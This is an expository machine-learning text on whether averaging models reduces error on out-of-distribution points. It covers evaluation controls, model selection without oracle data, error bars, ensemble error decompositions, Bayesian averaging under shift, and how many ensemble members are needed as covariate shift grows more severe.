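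For some scores, the gain can't be negative. Squared error, NLL and the Brier score are convex functions of the prediction, so the averaged prediction never scores worse than the members do on average, even when the inputs are random noise or anything else. For the Brier score, Abe and colleagues show that the gain is exactly the variance of the members' predictions. Finding a positive gain on outliers by one of these scores therefore only confirms an inequality, though the size of the gain is still informative. For accuracy and AUC, the gain can be negative.

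### The SPECTF anomaly

Ross and colleagues trained ensembles from random restarts on SPECTF, a dataset of heart scans from 267 patients. The average AUC was 0.80 on a random split and 0.83 on the radial split. Going by these figures, the remote patients were no harder to classify than average and perhaps a little easier. On their dataset of radar signals from the ionosphere, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.87, as one would expect.

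The comparison changes both the size of the training set and the mix of test patients. For the random split, Ross and colleagues trained on 64% of the patients and tested on a mixture of inliers and outliers. For the radial split, they trained on 50% and tested only on outliers. The smaller training set should lower the AUC, but the change of test patients could raise or lower it. For instance, if healthy scans mostly look alike and severe disease moves the measurements far from the average, the outer half will contain many obvious cases.

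The difference of 0.03 may also be due to chance. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.06 and 0.05, so the difference would be only about 1.2 standard errors even if all the runs were independent.

The missing control is the AUC on the same outliers for an ensemble trained on a random half of the patients. If that were 0.90, the shift would have lowered the AUC by 0.07, and the easy test patients would have hidden the drop. If it were 0.83, the shift would not have lowered the AUC, and we would learn very little about robustness from the radial split of SPECTF, whichever method scored highest. The published figures are compatible with both.

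### Four controls

| Control | Trained on | Tested on | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out inliers | Inliers | Other inliers | The total drop, including any difference in difficulty |
| Matched random sample | Inliers and outliers, same total number | The same outliers | The cost of having seen no outliers |
| Best single member | Inliers | The same outliers | The benefit of running the whole ensemble |
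| One large model | Inliers | The same outliers | The benefit of several models over one of equal size |

Held-out inliers are the easiest control, since they need no extra training, but they can't separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test cases. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts, illustrates this with finding wheat heads in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count even for a model trained on photographs from those regions.

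To check whether the shifted examples are simply harder, *WILDS* keeps the test set fixed and changes the training set. Where the data allow, it trains a control model on a mix of ordinary and shifted examples, about as many in total as in the original training set. On the wheat photographs, this control scored 63.3% and the model trained without shifted examples scored 49.6%, so the lower score was not simply due to the new regions being harder.

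With 1,000 rows split at the median distance, the researcher could train the main ensemble on the 500 inliers and divide the 500 outliers at random into halves A and B. They would train a control ensemble on A plus 250 random inliers, test it on B, and then repeat this with A and B swapped. Every outlier would then have one prediction from the main ensemble and one from a control that never trained on it, and every training set would have 500 rows. The control may be slightly weaker than it could be, because it has to fit both kinds of point at once. The researcher can check this by training a control on outliers alone, though with fewer rows.

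Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, used a similarly matched design for the related problem of recognising unknown classes in tables. They kept the unknown-class rows fixed and changed only the known-class test rows, replacing those from familiar sellers, patients or other entities with rows from new ones. AUC fell by 5 to 16 points across all eight detectors. Because nothing else had changed, they could attribute the whole drop to the new entities.

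The best single member is a fair control only if the researcher chooses it on inlier validation data. Choosing it by its score on the test outliers favors members that scored well by luck. If 13 members are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one will score about 3.3 points above the average.

The last control is one model with as many parameters as the whole ensemble. Ross and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 256 units, so a single network would need a hidden layer of 3,328 units to match a 13-member ensemble. In deeper networks the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so making each layer about 3.6 times as wide is enough to match 13 members. This control matters because Abe and colleagues found that four small image networks together matched one wider network almost exactly, with a Brier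 score of 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on newly collected ones.

The large model needs its own tuning, and ideally the ensemble should also be compared with single models of intermediate size, because an ensemble that beats an oversized network may still lose to a smaller one. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained 95,700 simple neural networks of different widths on eight large tables. Larger networks did better on ordinary test data, but under natural shifts, increasing size beyond about 100,000 parameters brought little consistent gain on most of the tables.

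### Choosing settings without looking at outliers

Ross and colleagues tuned their ensembles on labelled outliers. Research on domain generalisation suggests how much this can help. There, models train on data from several sources, such as photographs and paintings, and are tested on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets. They chose the settings using either held-out data from the training sources or data from the test source. They call the second approach "oracle" selection and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark.

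| Accuracy on the new source | Settings chosen on training sources | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, average of seven datasets | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, average | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Plain training, Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST | 51.8% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimisation adds a penalty intended to make a model rely on features that predict the label in the same way in every source. Oracle selection moves it from a point behind plain training to slightly ahead. Much of this gain comes from Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the relation between colour and label changes, which is not covariate shift. Still, the pattern is worrying for ensembles with a diversity penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same 20 tries, but Ross and colleagues tried more settings for the methods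 with a penalty. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the gap between the two kinds of selection to estimate how much test information has leaked.

Selecting on inliers avoids the leak, but it may not show how the models will do farther out. On a random split of the mushroom dataset, all six of Ross and colleagues' methods had an AUC of 1.0. If the settings also tie on inliers, the choice between them is arbitrary. A penalty that makes members differ away from the data may bring no visible benefit on inliers, so tuning on inliers could easily weaken the penalty. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real cases in which the models that did best under shift were somewhat less accurate on in-distribution data, so selecting on that data would miss them.

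How often the choice of validation data matters seems to depend on the amount of training data. Rubachev and colleagues tuned neural networks on either ordinary or shifted validation data, with training sets from 10,000 rows to around ten million. With smaller training sets, the choice usually made little difference to performance under shift. From about a million rows, networks tuned on ordinary data could get worse on shifted data as the training set grew, even while improving on ordinary data. Boosted trees were less affected. For a table with a few thousand rows, selecting models on inlier validation data is probably a reasonable default, although the study used natural shifts and a hard radial split may behave differently.

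A compromise is to validate on remote points that are separate from the test outliers. *WILDS* does this with its own shifted validation sets, and *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reserves one environment for model selection. In a radial split, the outer part of the training region can serve as the validation set.

The evidence for such schemes is mixed. The closest equivalent in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study was to hold out each training source in turn. Plain training then averaged 63.8% accuracy, against 67.0% with ordinary validation, though the difference is less than one percentage point without Colored MNIST. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on wildlife photographs from new cameras. They also found that settings need to be selected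 separately for each metric, so those chosen for AUC shouldn't be used to judge an ensemble's NLL.

### What the error bars measure

Error bars from reruns of a radial split mostly leave out the variation between samples of patients, so they can be too small. Ross and colleagues' results on sonar echoes are a likely example. The standard deviation for random restarts was 0.06 on random splits, which change both the training and test rows, and 0.02 on the radial split. The smaller figure doesn't mean the result on outliers is better established.

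Sampling variation is large in small test sets. The standard error of an accuracy a on n independent points is √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 4 points for an accuracy of 80% on 100 outliers. Comparing two models on the same outliers is more precise, because cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose an ensemble is right on 160 of 200 outliers and a single model on 154. If exactly one of them is right on only 10 cases, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 6 points. If there are 40 such cases, it runs from about −3 to 9 points.

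For scores without a simple formula, the paired bootstrap serves the same purpose. The researcher draws outliers with replacement, computes both models' scores on that draw, records the difference, and repeats a few thousand times. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026), on estimating blood pressure from optical pulse signals, uses such bootstrap intervals to identify which methods are statistically indistinguishable from the best.

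The bootstrap captures variation from the choice of test points but not from the choice of training set. Capturing both requires drawing new training samples and refitting every model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with new splits, starting weights and candidate settings, which meant training 45,900 networks. On small tables, this takes little compute. Papers should also state whether an error bar is a standard deviation (the spread of single runs) or a standard error (the uncertainty of their mean). With ten independent runs, the standard deviation is about three times as large as the standard error.

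### Accuracy on the line

An ensemble usually beats its members on inliers too, so a higher score on the outliers may only mean that it is a better model in general. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how well a model's accuracy on an ordinary test set predicts its accuracy on a shifted one. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to deep networks, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

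On many datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line after each accuracy a was replaced by its probit Φ⁻¹(a), the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability a. For 1,060 models trained on small everyday images and tested on a newly collected version of the same dataset, the line explained 99.7% of the variance. Bigger models, longer training and more training data moved models along the line but not off it.

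Suppose the line for single models is Φ⁻¹(outlier accuracy) = 0.7 · Φ⁻¹(inlier accuracy). A model with 90% accuracy on inliers should then reach 81.5% on outliers, and one with 95% should reach 87.5%. If each member of an ensemble scores 90% on inliers and 81.5% on outliers, and the ensemble scores 95% and 87.5%, averaging has added six points on the outliers and reduced the drop from inliers to outliers by one point. But a single model with 95% inlier accuracy should also reach 87.5% on outliers.

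Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as ρ = acc_out − β(acc_in), where β(acc_in) is the outlier accuracy that the line predicts. In the example, ρ is zero. They also define relative robustness, τ, as the improvement in outlier accuracy over the original model, which is six points in the example. A useful method needs both to be positive. Networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images had an average ρ of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but an average τ of −8.5 points, so they were less accurate on those frames than ordinary networks. Abe and colleagues applied the test to deep ensembles on two standard image datasets and found that the ensembles fell on the same line as single models.

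To draw the line for a new dataset, a researcher can train a few dozen single models of different widths on random subsets of the inliers. Partial correlation can also remove the effect of ordinary accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) used it to test whether larger image models are more robust. Larger models in one family did better under shift, but after controlling for ordinary accuracy, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.36, so higher ordinary accuracy explained the improvement.

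The linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy doesn't always hold. On tissue slides from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%. The relationship was also weak when they added plain random noise to images (R² = 0.44), but strong when the noise had the same covariance as the images (R² = 0.93). This agrees with their theory for linear classifiers on normally distributed classes, which predicts a line when the shift multiplies the whole covariance matrix by a constant. If the features are independent and normally distributed, a radial split increases the outliers' spread by the same factor in every direction. A PCA split makes them about 3.6 times as spread out along one direction and doesn't change their spread in the others, so a clean line seems less likely there. This is only weak evidence,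 because both splits cut the distribution in two, which the theory doesn't cover.

Sometimes accuracy under shift falls as ordinary accuracy rises. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can cause this, and Rubachev and colleagues saw similar reversals in their largest tables. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), where the link between a record's source and its label changes, the worst-served group's ordinary scores did not reliably predict its scores under shift.

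Without a line, β is undefined or very uncertain, so effective robustness calculated from it means little. The researcher can still compare the ensemble with single models that have the same inlier score, and with the matched random sample.

### A reporting checklist

- The numbers of training rows, test inliers and test outliers, with the share of each class.
- For yes-or-no labels, AUC and accuracy together with NLL or the Brier score. For numerical labels, the squared error and the median absolute error.
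- Inlier and outlier scores for the ensemble, its average member, the member that did best on inlier validation data, and a tuned single model of the same total size.
- The score on the same outliers after training on a random sample of equal size.
- How many settings each method could choose from, and on which data. If the choice used labelled outliers, mark the result as oracle selection and give the inlier-selected result beside it.
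- A paired interval for each difference that the paper relies on, and a statement of what changed between reruns.
- A plot of single models' outlier scores against their inlier scores, with the ensemble marked.
- Every dataset tried, including those where the matched control shows that the shift cost nothing.

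## When does averaging models reduce error on outliers?

For squared error, the ensemble's error at any input is lower than its members' average error by exactly the variance of their predictions there. On outliers, averaging may remove most of the error or almost none of it, depending on how similar the members' errors are.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose M members predict f₁, …, f_M for one patient, their mean is f̄ and the true value is y. Each member's error has two parts:

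fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y).

Now average over the members. The last term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero, and rearranging the rest leaves

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of an ensemble's mean prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby) derives this result and calls the spread the ambiguity. The result also holds for weighted averages if the weights sum to one.

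The derivation uses only M + 1 numbers and makes no assumption about which distribution the patient came from, so it holds for a typical patient and for one far outside the training data. Covariate shift can still change the size of either term.

Take two outliers that both have a true value of 0:

| Predictions | Mean | Members' average squared error | Ambiguity | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
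| 4, 1, −2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 5 | 4 | 16.67 | 0.67 | 16 |

Averaging removes 86% of the members' squared error for the first outlier and 4% for the second, where all three members overshoot by about the same amount.

Ambiguity doesn't depend on y, so a hospital can compute it before knowing a patient's outcome. It can never exceed the members' average squared error, so a large value means that this error is also large. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a small value is much less informative. The second outlier, for example, has an ambiguity of only 0.67 but an error of 16.

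Ambiguity can also increase without reducing the ensemble's error. Adding independent random noise with variance v to every member's predictions raises the members' average squared error by v and the ambiguity by (1 − 1/M)v. Averaging then removes more error, but the ensemble's squared error still rises by v/M.

### Bias, variance and covariance

The ambiguity decomposition describes models that someone has already trained. To predict how well averaging will work in general, we need to know how the predictions at an input would vary if the whole ensemble were trained again and again, with new samples of patients and new random starts. Let E be the average over these repetitions. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, expressed the expected error in terms of bias, variance and covariance. In the notation of Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity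 in Regression Ensembles*, for labels without noise,

E(f̄ − y)² = bias² + (1/M) var + (1 − 1/M) covar.

Here bias is the average difference between the members' predictions and y, var is their average variance, and covar is the average covariance between two different members. Noisy labels add a constant to the error. As M grows, the variance term shrinks towards zero, the bias term stays the same, and the weight on the covariance approaches 1. Brown and colleagues note that Markowitz published an equivalent formula in 1952 for investment portfolios, where adding more stocks likewise does little to reduce risk if they all fall together.

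If every member has variance s² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/M.

The variance of the average of M predictions is the sum of M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρs², divided by M². Suppose predictions of a hospital stay have a standard deviation of 3 days, so s² = 9. With ρ = 0.2, averaging five members reduces the variance to 3.24, and adding more members cannot reduce it below 1.8. With ρ = 0.8, five members reduce it only to 7.56, and the limit is 7.2.

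A large ensemble therefore removes (1 − ρ)s² from an expected squared error of bias² + s². The bias, s² and ρ can all change on outliers. For instance, if an inlier has bias² = 1, s² = 4 and ρ = 0.25, averaging removes 3 out of 5, or 60% of the error. If an outlier has bias² = 25, s² = 15 and ρ = 0.6, averaging removes 6 out of 40, which is twice as much error but only 15% of the total.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) shows that averaging models from a single family doesn't change their bias, whereas mixing families can reduce it. Suppose one family predicts 4 days too few for an outlier on average, and another predicts 2 days too many. Their squared biases average 10, but the mean of their predictions has a bias of 1 day and a squared bias of 1. If both predicted too few days, by 4 and by 2, the mean would have a squared bias of 9, and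 the second family would do better alone, with 4.

### Why variance grows away from the data

A straight line shows this most simply. Fit one by least squares to n patients whose ages have mean x̄ and standard deviation d, and let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels. The line's prediction at age x is the average label plus the fitted slope times (x − x̄). The average label has variance σ²/n, the slope has variance σ²/(nd²), and the two are uncorrelated, so the prediction's variance is

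(σ²/n)(1 + z²), where z = (x − x̄)/d.

An error in the slope has little effect on predictions near the centre of the data, but the effect grows in proportion to the distance from the centre. With 100 patients, ages averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and noise of 3 days, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 days at age 50 and 1.24 days at age 90, which makes the variance 17 times as large at age 90.

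A deep ensemble of such lines would not reduce the error. Least squares has a single solution here, so every restart ends at the same line and the ambiguity is zero everywhere, including at age 90. The variance comes entirely from which 100 patients were sampled, and all the members share that sample.

Bagged lines give different predictions at age 90, which at least reveals the uncertainty. But the average of many bagged lines is close to the line fitted to the original sample, so the ensemble has lower error than its average member mainly because resampling made each member worse.

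Neural networks do vary between restarts. The variance of one network's prediction splits into two parts, s² = V_sample + V_start. V_start is the variance between restarts on the same data. V_sample is the variance that would remain between different training samples if one averaged infinitely many restarts on each. The expected squared error of a deep ensemble is then

bias² + V_sample + V_start/M.

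In the earlier formula, ρ = V_sample/(V_sample + V_start). The members' disagreement reflects only V_start, so they can agree closely on an outlier even when a different sample of patients would have changed all their answers.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) tests which part is larger by randomly reweighting the training examples to imitate new samples and training an ensemble on each version. On average, uncertainty from the sample was 0.21 times as large as uncertainty from the random start for small everyday photographs, and 0.55 times for skin lesions, with only 900 training images. Two other tasks fell in between. If the same ratios held for variance, ρ would lie between 0.17 and 0.35, and a large deep ensemble would remove roughly 65% to 83% of the variance.

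That is encouraging, but Jain and Bates measured uncertainty with entropy and reported results for ordinary test points. The straight line shows that the sample can account for all the variance, and neither part of the variance includes the bias. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly prove that, for some models that average over random partitions of the input space, enough members can control the variance even under severe shifts.

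### Averaging probabilities and counting votes

For classifiers that output probabilities, the earlier point that averaging never scores worse on log loss (NLL) than the members do on average follows from Jensen's inequality for the upward-bending curve −ln p. If pᵢ is the probability that member i gives to the correct label, then

−ln((1/M) Σ pᵢ) ≤ −(1/M) Σ ln pᵢ.

Wood and colleagues give the difference between the two sides explicitly: for a single correct label, it is the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of the pᵢ divided by their geometric mean. Suppose two members give pneumonia probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If the patient has pneumonia, averaging lowers the log loss by 0.02. If not, the relevant probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, and it lowers the log loss by 0.22. Unlike ambiguity, this gain depends on the label, so it can't be computed for unlabelled outliers. (Averaging the logarithms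 of the probabilities and rescaling the result restores a formula that doesn't need the label.)

Adding members to a majority vote can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether each member is more likely to be right or wrong. If each member is right with probability 0.6 and their errors are independent, three members are right 65% of the time and 25 members about 85% of the time. If that probability is 0.4, three members are right 35% of the time and 25 members only about 15%. According to *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023), adding members never increases the expected loss if the loss is convex, but the chance of a classification error eventually rises with each added member on points where a large enough ensemble would choose the wrong label.

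Over a whole test set, the majority vote's error rate depends on how the members' mistakes are distributed across the outliers. Suppose three members make 12 mistakes between them on ten outliers, an average error rate of 40%. If two members are wrong on each of six outliers and none are wrong on the other four, the vote is wrong on 60% of the outliers. If two are wrong on each of two outliers and one is wrong on each of the other eight, the vote is wrong on 20%.

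For two classes, the vote's error on a point equals the members' average error minus the share of members that disagree with the majority when the majority is right, and plus that share when it is wrong. Wood and colleagues call the disagreement "good" diversity in the first case and "bad" diversity in the second. If two of three members are wrong, their average error is two thirds, and the disagreement of the third member adds one third, so the vote's error is 1.

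There is a limit to the damage. The vote can only fail when at least half the members are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice their average. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, prove that voting does no worse than the average member if the ensemble meets a condition they call competence. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on a random test point. The ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and 1/2,

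P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t).

Roughly, the majority of models must be narrowly right at least as often as it is narrowly wrong, whatever margin counts as narrow. Theisen and colleagues found that this was true on held-out data for a wide range of models and tasks. It may still fail on outliers, because a shift in the data could turn many narrowly right votes into narrowly wrong ones.

They also bound the benefit of voting. For a competent ensemble with two classes, let r be the rate at which two members disagree divided by their average error rate. Voting removes a fraction of the average error between r − 1 and r. If members are wrong on 10% of inliers and disagree on 12%, r is 1.2 and voting removes at least a fifth of the error. If they are wrong on 30% of outliers and disagree on 15%, r is 0.5 and voting removes at most half of the error, even though they disagree more often than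 on inliers.

### Where shared errors come from

Each tree in a random forest predicts a constant beyond the range of the training data. Suppose hospital stays lengthen by 0.1 days per year of age and no training patient is over 80. If the patients in a tree's outermost leaf have an average age of 78, the tree predicts a 78-year-old's stay for a 97-year-old, which is 1.9 days too short. Other trees have slightly different leaves, so the size of the error varies slightly, but they all predict too short a stay. A thousand trees would give similar predictions, and their average would still be nearly two days too short.

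Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) fail differently. A ReLU passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network's output consists of finitely many linear pieces, and far enough from the data in any direction, the prediction follows a straight line. If members have different slopes, the variance of their predictions grows with the square of the distance. But if the true relation curves upwards like a parabola, the gap between it and any straight line grows with the square of the distance, and the squared error with the fourth power, so the error that members share eventually dominates. If the true relation levels off instead, the variance and the squared bias grow at the same rate, and averaging may remain useful much further out.

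Networks also tend to rely on the simplest feature that fits the training data. In the earlier example with points in two opposite quadrants, a left-right rule and an up-down rule fit equally well. If the correct boundary between up and down were a complicated zigzag, most or all restarts would probably learn the straight left-right boundary, and their averaged prediction in the empty quadrants would be confident and wrong. A new random start changes the path that training takes, but not the bias toward simple features. Krogh and Vedelsby likewise observed that strongly biased networks implement similar functions and agree even outside the training set.

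Abe and colleagues found that the members of deep ensembles of image classifiers usually disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Since the gain in Brier score from averaging equals the variance of the members' predictions, averaging also helps more on those inputs. But when they compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same for ordinary and shifted images. The members disagreed more on shifted images because each was more uncertain, and their disagreement added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar.

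### When Bayesian averaging makes things worse

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over the weights, updates it using the training data, and averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighting each by its updated probability. In practice, it averages over a sample of networks. One reason to expect this to work well on outliers is that the full average includes every explanation consistent with the data.

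*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that Bayesian averaging can increase error on outliers. The paper used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that samples accurately from the posterior distribution over network weights. On ordinary photographs, the Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network. A Bayesian network for handwritten digits did no better than guessing when the images were brightened or covered with artificial fog, while a deep ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

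They explain this using the corner pixels of the digit images, which are black (zero) in every training example. The weights on these pixels always multiply zero during training, so the data don't change their prior distribution, and each sampled network has random weights there. If noise makes the corner pixels nonzero at test time, those random weights affect the prediction. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights pushes these weights to zero, so the network ignores the corners.

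Averaging would cancel out the random weights in a linear model, but a ReLU prevents this. If a corner pixel has brightness 1 and its weight w follows a standard normal distribution, a hidden unit that receives only this pixel outputs max(0, w), which averages about 0.4 instead of zero. By Jensen's inequality, the Bayesian average still has a log loss no higher than the average log loss of its sampled networks, but those networks are much worse than the conventional one.

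The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise along different principal components of the digit images. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hurt the Bayesian average badly but barely affected the single network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variance. Shifting, rotating or scaling the digits mostly preserves the constant sums, and the Bayesian networks were competitive on images changed in these ways.

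In tabular data, if a radial split leaves a rare category out of training, that category's column is constant in the same way. A deep ensemble avoids the problem if its members are trained with a penalty on large weights. Izmailov and colleagues note that without this penalty, the weights on such a column keep their random starting values, so the ensemble can have a version of the same problem.

The prior may be partly to blame when Bayesian averaging does poorly on outliers. A standard prior treats a corner pixel as being as likely to matter as a central one, which is implausible for handwritten digits. Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior that keeps first-layer weights close to zero along directions in which the training inputs barely vary, and it made Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles in most of their tests. Priors with heavier tails didn't solve the problem, and neither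 did artificially concentrating the distribution on the most probable networks.

Even with the new prior, the Bayesian average was less accurate than a single network on photographs with altered contrast. The experiments also used only small networks and datasets, because accurate sampling takes a lot of computation, so they don't show how well the new prior works for large ones.

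## How many members does an ensemble need as the shift grows more severe?

How many members are enough depends on how fast the training data thin out towards the outliers. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly proved this in November 2026 for a type of tree ensemble that is simple enough to analyse. In their main example, a whole number *a* measures the severity of the shift, and *a* + 2 members are enough to learn at the best rate that any method can guarantee for shifts of that severity.

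### Transfer exponents

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how scarce training points are near a test point x by drawing a ball B(x, r) of radius r around it. They compare the probability that a test point falls in the ball, Q(B(x, r)), with the probability that a training point does, P(B(x, r)). A number γ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C,

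Q(B(x, r)) / P(B(x, r)) ≤ C · r^(−γ)

for every test point x and every radius r up to the width of the data. The smallest such γ describes how quickly training data become scarce, relative to test data, as one zooms in on the worst test point. If the density ratio q(x)/p(x) has an upper limit, γ is 0.

Suppose a hospital treats patients aged 50 to 100, and let x run from 0 at age 100 to 1 at age 50. Future patients are spread evenly over these ages, but the training patients have density (a + 1)x^a, so very old patients are rare among them. With a = 2, 10% of future patients are over 95, compared with 0.1% of training patients, a ratio of 100. For patients over 99 and a half, the shares are 1% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 10,000. Shrinking the radius tenfold multiplies the ratio by 10², so the transfer exponent is 2, and in general it is a. (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly give it as a + 1, but their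 own definition gives a.)

Because this exponent depends only on the worst point, it can overstate how hard a shift is. *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression* (Pathak, Ma and Wainwright, 2022) instead averages 1/P(B(X, r)) over random test points X. If this average grows no faster than r^(−γ) as r shrinks, γ is an integrated transfer exponent. The integrated exponent also reflects the dimension of the data, so evenly spread data in d dimensions have an exponent of d even without a shift.

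Suppose the true relation f has smoothness b, between 0 and 1, meaning that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|^b for some constant L. If b = 1, the slope of f never exceeds L. Pathak and colleagues prove that with n training points and an integrated exponent γ, the best guarantee for the mean squared error shrinks as n^(−2b/(2b+γ)). A severe shift can therefore make a problem with one feature as hard as an unshifted problem with several features.

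In the hospital example, the integrated exponent is also a, which gives a rate of n^(−2b/(2b+a)). The worst-point exponent guarantees only n^(−2b/(2b+a+1)). For a = 2 and b = 1, the two rates are n^(−1/2) and n^(−2/5).

Galbraith and Kpotufe (2023), in *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift*, define a similar average for single decision trees by summing Q(cell)/P(cell) over the cells of a grid. They compare two training densities on a square, both with a worst-point exponent of 3. One vanishes over a larger part of the square and has an averaged exponent of 4, while the other's is 3. The worst-point exponent is the same for both because it doesn't depend on how many test points are badly covered.

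### An ensemble of random partitions

Each member of Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly's ensemble cuts the input space into cells at random, without using the training data. With one feature, the cuts fall along the line at an average rate of λ per unit of length, so a larger λ means smaller cells. To predict at x, the ensemble takes the cell Zₘ(x) that contains x in each partition m and pools the training labels Yᵢ from all M cells:

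f̂(x) = Σₘ Σᵢ Yᵢ · 1{Xᵢ ∈ Zₘ(x)} / Σₘ Σᵢ 1{Xᵢ ∈ Zₘ(x)}.

The indicator 1{…} is 1 if training point Xᵢ lies in the cell and 0 otherwise, so a point in three of the cells counts three times. If all the cells are empty, the prediction is 0.

An ordinary random forest averages the members' predictions instead of pooling their data. *Random forests and kernel methods* (Scornet, 2015) studied the pooled version because it is easier to analyse, and found that it compared well with ordinary forests. Suppose one member's cell for a 98-year-old contains a single training patient, who stayed 12 days. Another member's cell contains the same patient and three others, with an average stay of 8 days across the four. An ordinary forest predicts 10 days. Pooling gives (12 + 4 × 8)/5 = 8.8 days, because the nearly empty cell gets less weight.

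The pooled data come from the union of the M cells. With one feature, a cell extends from x to each side by an exponentially distributed distance with mean 1/λ (ignoring the ends of the data). The union extends to each side as far as the cell that reaches farthest on that side. With four members, this distance averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1, times as far as a single cell.

More importantly, the union is rarely tiny. On a given side, a single cell has about a 1% chance of extending less than a hundredth of the average distance. The chance that all four cells do is about one in 100 million.

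### Bias and variance in the error bound

Let U be the union of the cells around x, D the largest diameter among them, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of the label noise. If all the training points come from the shifted distribution P, the expected squared error at x is at most

L² · E[D^(2b)] + ((18Mσ² + f(x)²)/n) · E[min(n, 1/P(U))].

The part with D bounds the squared bias. A training patient at distance h from x has an expected label within Lh^b of the correct one, and no pooled patient is farther than D. Making the cells smaller shrinks this bound in proportion to λ^(−2b). Adding members increases it, because the largest random cell tends to be bigger when there are more of them, but only by a factor of about (log M)^(2b).

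The rest mostly bounds the variance. About nP(U) training points fall in the union, and averaging k independent labels divides the noise variance by k. The f(x)² covers the case where every cell is empty and the ensemble predicts 0. The factor M accounts for the uneven weights of points that lie in several cells. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly say this factor may be too pessimistic for large ensembles.

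The discrepancy is the average of 1/P(U) over test points and random partitions. It can't increase when the ensemble gains a member, because the union U never shrinks.

### The thresholds when data thin out near zero

In the hospital example, the cells of the patients closest to 100 reach down to x = 0. If the union extends a distance R to the right of x, it covers the interval from 0 to x + R and has training probability (x + R)^(a+1). Averaging the reciprocal of this probability over test points between 0 and R gives a constant times R^(−a), which is very large when R is small.

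The probability that R is very small depends on M. For small t, the chance that all M cells extend less than t to the right is about (λt)^M, so the density of R near zero is proportional to t^(M−1). The average of R^(−a) therefore contains the integral of t^(M−1−a) starting at zero. This integral is infinite if M ≤ a and finite if M ≥ a + 1.

Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly prove that the discrepancy is infinite for M ≤ a. For M ≥ a + 2, they prove that the ensemble reaches the rate n^(−2b/(2b+a)) if λ grows as n^(1/(2b+a)). They do not settle the case M = a + 1, though the integral suggests that a + 1 members would also be enough.

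| With b = 1 | a = 2 | a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients over 95 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Infinite discrepancy | 1 or 2 members | 1 to 5 members |
| Left open | 3 members | 6 members |
| Best guaranteed rate | 4 or more members | 7 or more members |
| That rate | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/7) |
| Training data needed to halve the error bound | 4 times as much | 11 times as much |

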